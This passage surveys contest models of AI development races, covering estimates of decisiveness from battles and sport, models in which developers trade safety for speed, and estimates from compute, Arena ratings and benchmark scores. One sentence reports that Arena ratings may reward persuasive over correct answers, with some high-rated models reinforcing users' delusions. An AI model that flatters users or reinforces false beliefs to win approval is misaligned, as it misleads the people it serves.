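Nearly all these estimates come from contests between two sides, so they can't be used to test the axiom that the odds between A and B are the same whoever else competes. With three or more contestants, researchers can test it by estimating the model with everyone included, then again with one contestant removed. If the axiom holds, the two sets of results should differ only by chance.

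Jia and colleagues report that the axiom fails in many real contests. An m estimated from contests between two sides may therefore give the wrong shares in a market with five companies, especially if some of them sell nearly identical products. The probit form, which assumes that luck follows a bell curve, can avoid the axiom by allowing the luck of similar contestants to be correlated, but it is harder to work with.

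### Telling the formulas apart

The ratio and difference forms predict nearly the same chance of winning for contests of ordinary size. The average force in Hwang's battles was about 21,000 soldiers. If one of two armies of that size gained another 10,000 soldiers, its chance of winning would be 57 percent under the fitted ratio form and 55 percent under the fitted difference form.

Hwang could still compare the ratio and difference forms because the armies in his data ranged from 1,000 to 260,000 soldiers. The fitted ratio form gives an army twice the size of its enemy a 62 percent chance of winning, however large the two armies are. Under the fitted difference form, that chance is 50.5 percent when 2,000 soldiers face 1,000 and 73 percent when 100,000 face 50,000.

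The ratio form fitted clearly better. The recorded results were about 300,000 times more likely under it than under the difference form, though it correctly predicted only seven more of the 315 battles. Hwang also estimated a more general formula with an extra parameter that equals 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. The parameter's estimated value was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. In *The shape of success*, Peeters (2011) also found that the ratio form fits the four major American sports leagues better.

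Types of luck are much harder to tell apart. The difference form assumes a slightly lopsided distribution of luck and the probit form assumes a bell curve, but their predictions are almost identical. Jia and colleagues cite a 1965 comparison that favoured the probit form on three sets of psychological data and a 1966 comparison that favoured the difference form on six. A later survey concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data.

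Jia and Skaperdas report that the NBA data favour the probit form. In Jia's 2006 draft, however, the probit form allowed for home advantage and gave each team its own response to spending, whereas the ratio form used one m for all teams and left out home advantage. If the later comparison kept these differences, the result may be due more to the extra detail than to the assumed distribution of luck.

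Predictions about concentration depend far more on whether the model uses the ratio of the two sides' efforts or the difference between them than on the type of luck it assumes. The evidence from battles and sport favours the ratio form, at least where both sides make a serious effort. This evidence is of little use for predicting what happens when one side makes no effort, because the data don't include armies and teams that don't turn up.

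### What carries over to AI developers

The estimates vary mainly with what researchers count as effort. For measures close to what money buys, m is 0.70 (soldiers) and 1.27 (players' pay). It is higher for measures that already include skill or success, at 1.83 for runs, 3.42 for combat power and 14 for points. One would expect a similar pattern for AI, with a higher m for the quality of a developer's models than for its spending.

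The values of m for soldiers and pay also lie on opposite sides of 1, above which leads grow if rivals share revenue and reinvest all of it. After six rounds, a lead of 1.5 to 1 would shrink to 1.05 to 1 under the battlefield estimate (m = 0.70) but grow to 5.5 to 1 under the basketball estimate (m = 1.27).

There is no good reason to choose either the basketball estimate or the battle estimate for AI developers. Every basketball team puts five players on court, so a richer team can buy better players but not more of them, and the league limits pay partly to keep its teams evenly matched. AI developers can keep adding chips as long as they can pay for them. The armies in Hwang's data fought for a day or two over a prize that only one side could win, while AI developers compete for years over customers who can buy from several of them at once.

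An estimate for AI would need many contests in which researchers knew each developer's effort before the result. It would also need some upsets, because if large developers always beat small ones, ever larger advantages would fit the data equally well and the regression would have no finite answer. Individual purchases could supply thousands of observations, but many customers respond to the same new model, so their choices are not independent. Counting each major release as one contest would avoid this problem, but it could take decades to collect even the 200 contests in the invented example, which narrowed m only to between 0.1 and 1.9.

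## Formal models of the race between AI developers

In the contests described so far, rivals can only take the prize from each other. Formal models of the AI race add a shared danger. A developer can move faster by taking less care, but a disaster at one developer ruins them all. Decisiveness therefore affects how much risk developers take, as well as who wins. The more a small gain in speed improves a developer's chances, the more safety it will give up to get it.

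The models range from a race that the best performer always wins to one in which a year's lead makes victory only somewhat more likely. Modellers who put a number on decisiveness either assumed it or fitted it to an assumed scenario.

### When the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model of this kind. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins for certain, as in an all-pay auction. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. If there is no disaster, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

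The highest possible capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and explains that when μ is high, a team probably has to give up only a small part of its score to reach a given level of safety.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and A leads B by 0.3. B can overtake A by setting its safety more than 0.3 below A's. If A chooses safety s, B gets almost s − 0.3 by overtaking and (1 − e)s by losing, where e is the enmity between the teams. A therefore stays ahead only if its safety is at most 0.3/e. At maximum enmity (e = 1), A chooses 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. At e = 0.5, A chooses 0.6, and the risk is 40 percent.

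Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it usually narrows the leader's advantage over the next-best team. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). At maximum enmity, the risk of disaster is then 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

*Racing to the Precipice* also finds that teams can take more risk when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, because doing so could decide the race.

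One race can also contain contests of different decisiveness. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams compete over many rounds of development and share each round's market revenue in proportion to their speed, which is the ratio form with m = 1. A team that moves 50 percent faster than a careful rival by ignoring safety earns 60 percent of each round's revenue. But the faster team also always reaches the final objective first, so the race to the end is perfectly decisive.

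### When luck also matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the result. They keep the choice between safety and performance from Armstrong and colleagues' model, but have two states compete under the difference form. Their decisiveness parameter, m, multiplies the gap in performance, so it corresponds to contest sensitivity (k), not to the exponent in the ratio form. As k grows without limit, their results for known capabilities approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

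A state has little reason to cut safety if doing so barely changes its chance of winning. When two states know they are equally capable, giving up a small amount of safety raises a state's chance of winning by k/4 times that amount. In equilibrium, each state balances this gain against the greater risk of disaster by choosing a safety level of 2/(ke), up to a maximum of 1. At maximum enmity (e = 1), both states are fully safe when k is 2. The risk of disaster is 50 percent when k is 4 and 80 percent when k is 10.

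Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with k when states know only their own capability or neither state's, except where the risk is zero. When both capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher at the highest values of k than at the lowest. In their simulations of this case, risk rises sharply with k, then falls slightly once k exceeds 20. A reckless laggard can win by luck, but this happens less often as luck matters less.

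Publishing capabilities makes close races more dangerous and unequal ones safer. Suppose k is 6 and enmity is at its maximum. If both states know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 0.33, and the risk of disaster is 67 percent. If both know that A leads by 0.5, A chooses 0.58 and B chooses 0.23. A then wins 71 percent of the time, and the overall risk falls to 52 percent.

In the main simulation, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, publication is the more dangerous policy only when k is above about 6. At that value, a state that cuts its safety by 0.1 while its rival changes nothing multiplies its odds of winning by 1.8, and abandoning safety entirely multiplies them by about 400.

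Publication becomes safer than secrecy at lower values of k because most of its risk comes from states that know they are nearly level. When k is high, small cuts in safety strongly affect these states' chances of winning, so they become much more careful as k falls. Under secrecy, much of the risk comes from weak states that expect to be behind and cut safety to compensate, and their behaviour changes more slowly as k falls. The crossover at k = 6 can't be used as a benchmark for real AI developers because it depends on the model's units, in which full safety reduces performance by one unit.

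Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that they could build a bomb. The United States greatly increased spending on developing one and later carried out the Trinity test, despite Edward Teller's fear that it could ignite the atmosphere. But the United States also entered the war in this period, which would have encouraged secrecy and haste even if scientific uncertainty had stayed the same.

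Their Cold War examples show how secrecy can mislead a rival. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and rapidly built more missiles. By the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had built 40 and the Soviet Union only four. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a Soviet lead, and the United States responded by speeding up its satellite programme.

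The loser's carelessness can also reduce safety, since several developers may test dangerous systems before one wins. In an extension of the model, overall safety depends partly on the loser's choice. Each state then takes on the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both choose less safety.

A large lead doesn't always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits to deploy unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

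*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes the same incentive depend on technological uncertainty. A side that races lowers its safety level s from 1 to 0.85 and gains a boost equal to (1 − s) divided by the uncertainty. If two rivals are evenly matched and only one races, the boost raises its chance of winning to 73 percent when the uncertainty is 0.15 and to 95 percent when it is 0.05.

### Gan's contest over arrival dates

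Gan models a race between companies in which each lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the lab chooses how much goes to capability research. The race covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If a lab devotes half its compute to capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

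The difference form allocates a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. Every lab also keeps some value even if it loses. A catastrophe at any lab destroys both the prize and the value the labs would have kept, and faster development makes a catastrophe more likely because safety researchers have less time to learn.

Suppose N identical labs are level and one considers arriving a month later. Three quantities determine its decision:

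- **Discounting.** The lab receives its money a month later, which costs it a fraction r of its expected payoff.
- **The prize.** The lab becomes less likely to win, which costs it a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ is contest sensitivity per month, and π is the prize's share of the combined value of all the labs.
- **Safety.** A month of delay at every lab would reduce the industry's cumulative hazard by V. One lab's delay reduces it by only V/N.

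The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent per month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, it is about 8.3 percent per month. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of this. If one rule bound all three labs, delay wouldn't change anyone's chance of winning, and the whole reduction in hazard would count. The hurdle would then be r, or 0.25 percent per month.

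At κ = 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two equally matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time. The contest is fairly noisy, but it still produces an intense race.

| Scenario | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, κ = 0.075 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
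| Three labs, κ halved | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three labs, κ doubled | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, κ = 0 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Two labs, κ = 0.075 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five labs, κ = 0.075 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The research share changes so much because it has little effect on arrival dates. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a lab that starts slowly has far more compute later. Cutting research from 50 to 25 percent of compute delays arrival by only about four months, so a lab that wants a much later date must cut research drastically. A lab can devote at most 95 percent of its compute to research, because safety always takes 5 percent.

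In Gan's model, the danger comes both from the contest and from each lab ignoring most of the harm that its speed does to the others. The share attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first, by lowering κ from 0.075 to 0, reduces the probability of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, or 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If Gan first makes every lab count all the hazard from its own research, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

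### What a sensitivity of 0.075 means

Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research and set κ to match. At that share, V is 8.3 percent per month in the model, so the right-hand side of the condition must also equal 8.3 percent. Discounting and the ignored harm to other labs account for only 0.75 percentage points, and Gan attributes the other 7.5 to the contest.

This determines only the product of κ and π. A small prize in a decisive contest can give a lab the same incentive as a large prize in a noisy one. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half the labs' combined value. If it made up a quarter, κ would have to be 0.15, and a one-year lead would multiply a lab's odds by 6. If it made up three-quarters, κ would have to be 0.05, and the same lead would multiply the odds by 1.8.

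The fitted value depends even more on how dangerous Gan assumes AI to be. The main calibration takes its 75 percent probability of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also runs a case with 25 percent, where V is only 1.7 percent per month at the assumed research share. With the prize share still at one-half, κ must then be about 0.01, and a one-year lead multiplies the odds by only 1.1. κ is lower even though nothing about customers or competition has changed, because the calibration rests on the inference that labs willing to race through greater danger must have more to gain by arriving early.

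No positive κ makes labs choose a research share of 50 percent if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same is true if the assumed probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the harm to others that labs ignore already push them beyond that share.

Gan's equation for arrival dates makes it possible to convert κ into a decisiveness parameter for compute. The equation is

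exp(γT) = 1 + (x0/x)^0.5 × (exp(18γ) − 1)

T is the arrival date in months, x is the share of compute devoted to research, x0 is 50 percent, and γ is the growth rate of research capacity, which doubles every year. Doubling compute at the same research share has the same effect as doubling x, and brings arrival forward from 18 months to about 14.4. At κ = 0.075, this 3.6-month lead multiplies the odds by about 1.3. In the ratio form, doubling effort multiplies the odds by 2^m, so m is about 0.4.

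A lab with twice its rival's compute would therefore win 57 percent of the time. The conversion holds only for small differences in compute, because extra compute adds less and less to the lead. Ten times the compute gives a lead of about 10 months and odds of 2.1 to 1, which corresponds to an m of 0.33. Even unlimited compute would give a lead of no more than the full 18 months, so the odds would never exceed 3.9 to 1.

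This value of m, 0.4, is below the estimates for soldiers (0.70) and basketball players' pay (1.27), but it follows from Gan's assumptions and is not another estimate. It would be about 0.8 if the prize were a quarter of the labs' value, and about 0.05 in the case with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe. Effective decisiveness would be even lower if doubling a lab's budget less than doubled its compute.

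### Open research and the White House Accord

Labs in Gan's model would stop racing if each published its capability findings immediately. They would all work from the same frontier and arrive together, so speed would not improve any lab's odds of winning. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each would have to weigh the full danger. Gan finds that labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule.

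In practice, publication would achieve less than it does in Gan's model. A lab that delays releasing its findings keeps a lead during the delay, and it can keep some research private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also use published findings.

Restraint by a single lab also has a limited effect. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would bring.

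Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, includes no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

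In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because it changes neither the prize nor how speed affects the odds of winning. Each lab therefore gains as much as before from arriving early. This conclusion doesn't depend on the fitted value of κ, since any positive value gives labs a reason to race.

The accord could still make development safer. If audits led every lab to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent, labs would respond by raising their research share to the remaining 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With a common rule on speed, the same safety share would reduce it to 4 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would race faster, which would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit.

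These results assume that the accord's audits don't directly slow development, as they would if an auditor's objections led a lab to postpone a new AI system. Gan doesn't model how well auditors do their work or how labs would respond to an unfavourable report. Labs in the model also choose one research share at the start and can't change it when a rival gets ahead.

### When developers can react to each other

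In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that react to each other. Each develops its technology at a constant speed until it decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. The firms then keep earning profits from what they have built.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from more development, the race can't continue forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in any equilibrium, neither firm goes beyond the point where it would want to stop if its rival's technology stayed where it was, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. They also find a minimum, which is where a firm would stop if its rival had never begun.

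One of their examples uses the difference form to divide the market, with technology levels as efforts and sensitivity γ. Each firm's profit is its market share multiplied by a value that grows by 30 percent per unit of technology. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 40 percent. The table shows the highest technology level the leading firm can reach.

| Sensitivity (γ) | Minimum | Maximum |
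|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 |

The maximum rises with sensitivity because tied firms gain more by moving slightly ahead. The minimum rises at first, then falls because a firm far ahead of its rival in a sensitive contest already has almost the whole market and gains little by continuing. High sensitivity can therefore produce either a longer race or an early victory for one firm.

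Fudenberg and Koh also examine an equilibrium in which one particular firm is the first to stop. Up to a sensitivity of about 1.8, both firms stop together at the maximum. Above that value, one stops early while the other continues and takes more than half the market. The firms start out identical, so in this equilibrium a more decisive contest creates inequality between them.

Observation matters because it lets a firm respond to its rival. If news that a rival has stopped travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever, since a firm that stopped would fall behind before its rival found out. This cannot happen if the news travels fast enough, although each firm would still prefer to stop second. To stop racing, firms must also trust each other to behave rationally. If each thinks its rival is likely to continue whatever happens, both keep racing.

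This is consistent with the finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that publication can increase the danger, because in their model states choose once and publication only tells them how close the race is. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms see what their rivals do and can hold back when their rivals do. Evidence that a competitor has paused may therefore help even in a highly decisive race where publishing capability scores would be harmful.

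In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and resume development instead of stopping for good. Safety knowledge advances at its own pace, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and the model has no contest success function.

Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year when both firms race, while safety advances at 60 percent of the firms' maximum speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, their profits grow by 12 percent a year and they avoid the risk. Both do better by slowing down if racing carries an effective hazard of more than 8 percent a year, because they give up 8 percentage points of growth.

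Even though both firms prefer restraint, a firm could still gain by racing alone, so restraint isn't guaranteed. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting restraint between evenly matched firms is not. When the hazard is intermediate, both are equilibria, and when it is high, only restraint is. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

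Restraint in this model also tends to make the firms more equal. The leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety, while the follower keeps developing until it catches up. A leader that agrees to slow down may therefore give up a lasting advantage as well as some immediate profit.

### Fewer developers, less racing and more power

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of firms affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between reaching AGI quickly and making it safe. When more firms share the same pool, they devote more of it to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

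A simple example shows how the number of developers interacts with decisiveness. Suppose n developers with equal resources compete under the ratio form, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. Suppose also that the probability of avoiding a disaster equals the fraction the winner spent on safety, and that losers get nothing whether or not a disaster occurs. Each developer then spends a fraction M/(1 + M) of its resources on speed, where M = m(1 − 1/n), and the risk of disaster equals that fraction.

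| Developers | Risk at m = 1 | Risk at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 60% |
| 5 | 44% | 71% |

In this example, reducing the number of developers from five to two lowers the risk by about 11 percentage points, while lowering the decisiveness parameter m from 3 to 1 lowers it by about 26. If the contest were highly decisive, a regulator who could only change the number of developers would leave much of the risk in place.

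Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms in a sufficiently large market race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. Below that market size, giving each firm more resources can improve safety. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

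Having fewer developers would also give each one more power. In Gan's model, reducing the number of labs from three to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, but raises each lab's chance of winning the prize from a third to a half. A single lab would develop as slowly as labs under a common rule, with a 6 percent probability of catastrophe, and would be certain to get the prize. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics of government intervention already worry that intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits.

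The models differ in what they can say about this trade-off:

| Model | How performance affects winning | Number of developers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Highest score always wins | Fixed, any number | One winner by assumption |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Difference form, several sensitivities | Fixed at two | One winner by assumption |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Difference form, depends on uncertainty | Fixed at two | One winner by assumption; the size of the loser's loss varies |
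| Gan | Difference form, κ fitted to an assumed race | Fixed in each scenario | One lab wins the prize, but losers keep some value |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Difference form in one example | Fixed at two | Unequal market shares can result |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | No contest success function | Fixed at two | A gap in capability can grow or close |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed raises the chance of being first | Varied to compare markets | Consolidation is a possible policy |

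Only the two models by Fudenberg and Koh derive the gap between developers from the developers' own choices, and neither allows firms to enter or go bankrupt. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that further research could model states' decisions about whether to join the race. Papazyan's model, by contrast, explains how power becomes concentrated but doesn't include a shared disaster.

The payoffs in these models also leave out most of what people fear about concentrated power. Gan counts only the value of the labs, not consumers' losses under a monopoly or the political influence of a company with no equal. Enmity, which measures how much a losing developer minds a rival winning safely, comes closer but covers only the developers in the race. So these models can show that consolidation reduces racing, but not that it is desirable.

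Consolidation could also make the remaining developers race harder if each then had more to win. In Gan's model, the hurdle falls from 8.3 percent per month with three labs to 5.0 percent with two if the prize and the value each lab keeps stay the same. But if the prize became so large that losers kept almost nothing, the hurdle for two labs would be 8.0 percent. They would race nearly as hard as the original three, and the winner would have much more power.

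A common rule on speed avoids this problem in the model. It lowers the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent and leaves each of the three labs with a one-third chance of winning. But each lab would still gain by secretly speeding up, so the rule would need monitoring and enforcement. It would also require competitors to coordinate, and Gan argues that competition authorities should distinguish an agreement on the pace of research from one on prices or output.

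## Does more computing power buy a decisive lead?

Models of the AI race assume a value for how strongly performance affects winning. Researchers can estimate part of this relationship for compute, because AI models improve fairly regularly as developers train them with more compute.

### From compute to the odds of winning

If every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same amount to a model's capability, then a given gap in capability always corresponds to the same ratio of compute. If users also choose between two models according to the difference form, with capability as effort, then the odds of winning follow the ratio form, with compute as effort.

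Elo ratings, which chess players use, make the conversion easy. A player rated D points above an opponent has odds of winning of 10^(D/400), so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If a tenfold increase in compute adds E points, developer A with compute C1 leads developer B with compute C2 by E × log10(C1/C2) points. A's odds are therefore

10^(E × log10(C1/C2)/400) = (C1/C2)^(E/400)

This is the ratio form with m = E/400. If E were 400, m would be 1. If E were 100, m would be 0.25, and a developer with twice its rival's compute would win 54 percent of comparisons.

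Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) make the same connection in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They note that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength in a lottery where strength determines the number of tickets. They cite studies of Hex, Pentago and Connect Four in which Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. In Hex, a program with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two-thirds of games, so m is about 1. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits the same kind of line to programs trained on single-player tasks by comparing their results as if they had played each other.

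### What users' choices imply

The website Arena shows users answers from two anonymous language models to the same prompt, asks which they prefer and turns the votes into ratings similar to Elo. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) found that the ratings of frontier models rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, offers a rough test of how much extra scale helps. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who put its pretraining compute at ten times that of GPT-4. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*, testers preferred the new model to GPT-4o in 56.8 to 63.2 percent of queries, depending on the comparison. If GPT-4o used about as much compute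 as GPT-4, E is between 48 and 94 and m is between 0.12 and 0.23. OpenAI had also improved its methods between these models, so these estimates could be too high or too low.

A second estimate uses the growth of ratings over time. *What is LMArena actually measuring?* gives a trend of 159 points a year for models released up to early 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that compute for frontier training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. If compute had caused the whole rise in ratings, E would be 228 to 265 and m would be 0.57 to 0.66. These values are upper limits, because better training methods also raised the ratings. If those methods were worth another three- to fourfold increase in compute each year, m would be 0.31 to 0.37.

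Ratings seem to have risen more slowly since then. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, was rated 1,455. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527. If the two ratings are comparable, the top rating has risen by about 50 points a year. With compute still growing four- to fivefold a year, E would be at most about 85 and m at most about 0.2. But Arena has changed its methods, and developers may have put more of their compute into other kinds of training.

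These values of m describe which answers users prefer in paired comparisons, not which developer will win the industry. *What is LMArena actually measuring?* suggests that ratings may reward persuasive answers more than correct ones, since several models with unexpectedly high ratings also score badly on tests for reinforcing users' delusions. Rankings also depend on the test. No OpenAI model was in Arena's top 15 in November, although Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch's capability index.

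### What test scores imply

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, while controlling for release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.2 (an increase of 0.79 in the natural log of the odds), so the odds are proportional to compute raised to the power 0.34.

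This exponent equals m in a simple contest where A's and B's models answer equally hard questions, their mistakes are independent, and a developer wins whenever only its model is right. A's odds of winning are then A's odds of a correct answer divided by B's, so m is 0.34.

The gains from compute also appear smaller for larger models. Among models from major developers, the exponent is 0.48 for the half with less training compute and 0.20 for the half with more, though each estimate is based on only 61 models. The data exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the compute figures for some commercial models are uncertain estimates.

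Mertens and colleagues nevertheless attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to scale. This is compatible with a low m because compute grew so much over the period they studied. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best model from the start of that period. With an exponent of 0.34, that increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 18. Compute differs far less between competing developers at any one time.

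### How much compute the leading developers have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute available to five American developers in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last three columns show how the developers would divide a prize under the ratio form if they differed only in compute.

| Developer | Compute (thousand H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share at m = 0.2 | Share at m = 1 | Share at m = 2 |
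|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 22% | 28% | 36% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 21% | 26% | 30% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 19% | 16% | 12% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 18% | 10% | 5% |

Even at m = 2, compute differences of this size would not give any one company most of the prize. The compute ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either company could have had more.

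OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its capacity over time, and it reported only electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converts this into 103,000, 386,000 and about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, so OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

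A developer's relative lead in compute will widen only if its compute grows by a larger factor than its rivals'. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled again in 2026 and Anthropic's grew fivefold, OpenAI would go from having 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic to having 1.2 times as much, even though the absolute gap would grow.

### How far behind the followers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests to place AI models on one scale, even if they didn't all take the same tests (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025). According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals nearly a month of progress at the frontier.

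The table applies this rate to scores that Epoch AI published for models released by mid-June 2026.

| Developer | Model | Weights | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 161.0 | Less than 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Closed | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | 153.2 | 7 |
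| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | Open | 152.7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | Closed | 148.9 | 11 |

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The strongest open models in this group are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is about the same as the gap between China and the United States.

Comparing release dates gives a similar result. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4 in November 2025, and GLM-5.2 came within a point of it seven months later. But the scores are imprecise, with ranges of 149.0 to 159.7 for GLM-5.2 and 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so the true gap could be several months longer or much shorter.

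The gap between the leading American and Chinese models may be widening. In August 2025, GPT-5 led Alibaba's Qwen3-235B by 5 points, or about four months of progress. In December, Gemini 3 Pro led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 7 points, or about six months. The investor Tunguz describes a similar change on Arena, where open models kept pace with closed ones for nearly a year after DeepSeek released R1. Closed models then pulled ahead in 2026, which Tunguz attributes to better designs and the first models trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

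The overall lead rarely lasts long. GPT-4 had the highest index score for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months. Gemini 3 Pro led for only 23 days before GPT-5.2 Pro passed it. Developers with similar resources would take turns leading even if the contest were highly decisive, so these short leads are not evidence of a low m.

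A gap in capability also translates into a smaller gap in user preference. In November 2026, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an inexpensive Chinese model, had an Arena rating 46 points below the leader's, which means users would prefer the leading model 57 percent of the time. Arena puts MiMo's price at about a tenth of the frontier price.

### When less compute was enough

Among the five American developers, those with more compute at the end of 2025 generally had better models by June 2026, and SpaceXAI had the least compute and the lowest score. But Anthropic scored 6 points higher than Google with about a quarter less compute. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of compute from the effects of staff, methods and release dates.

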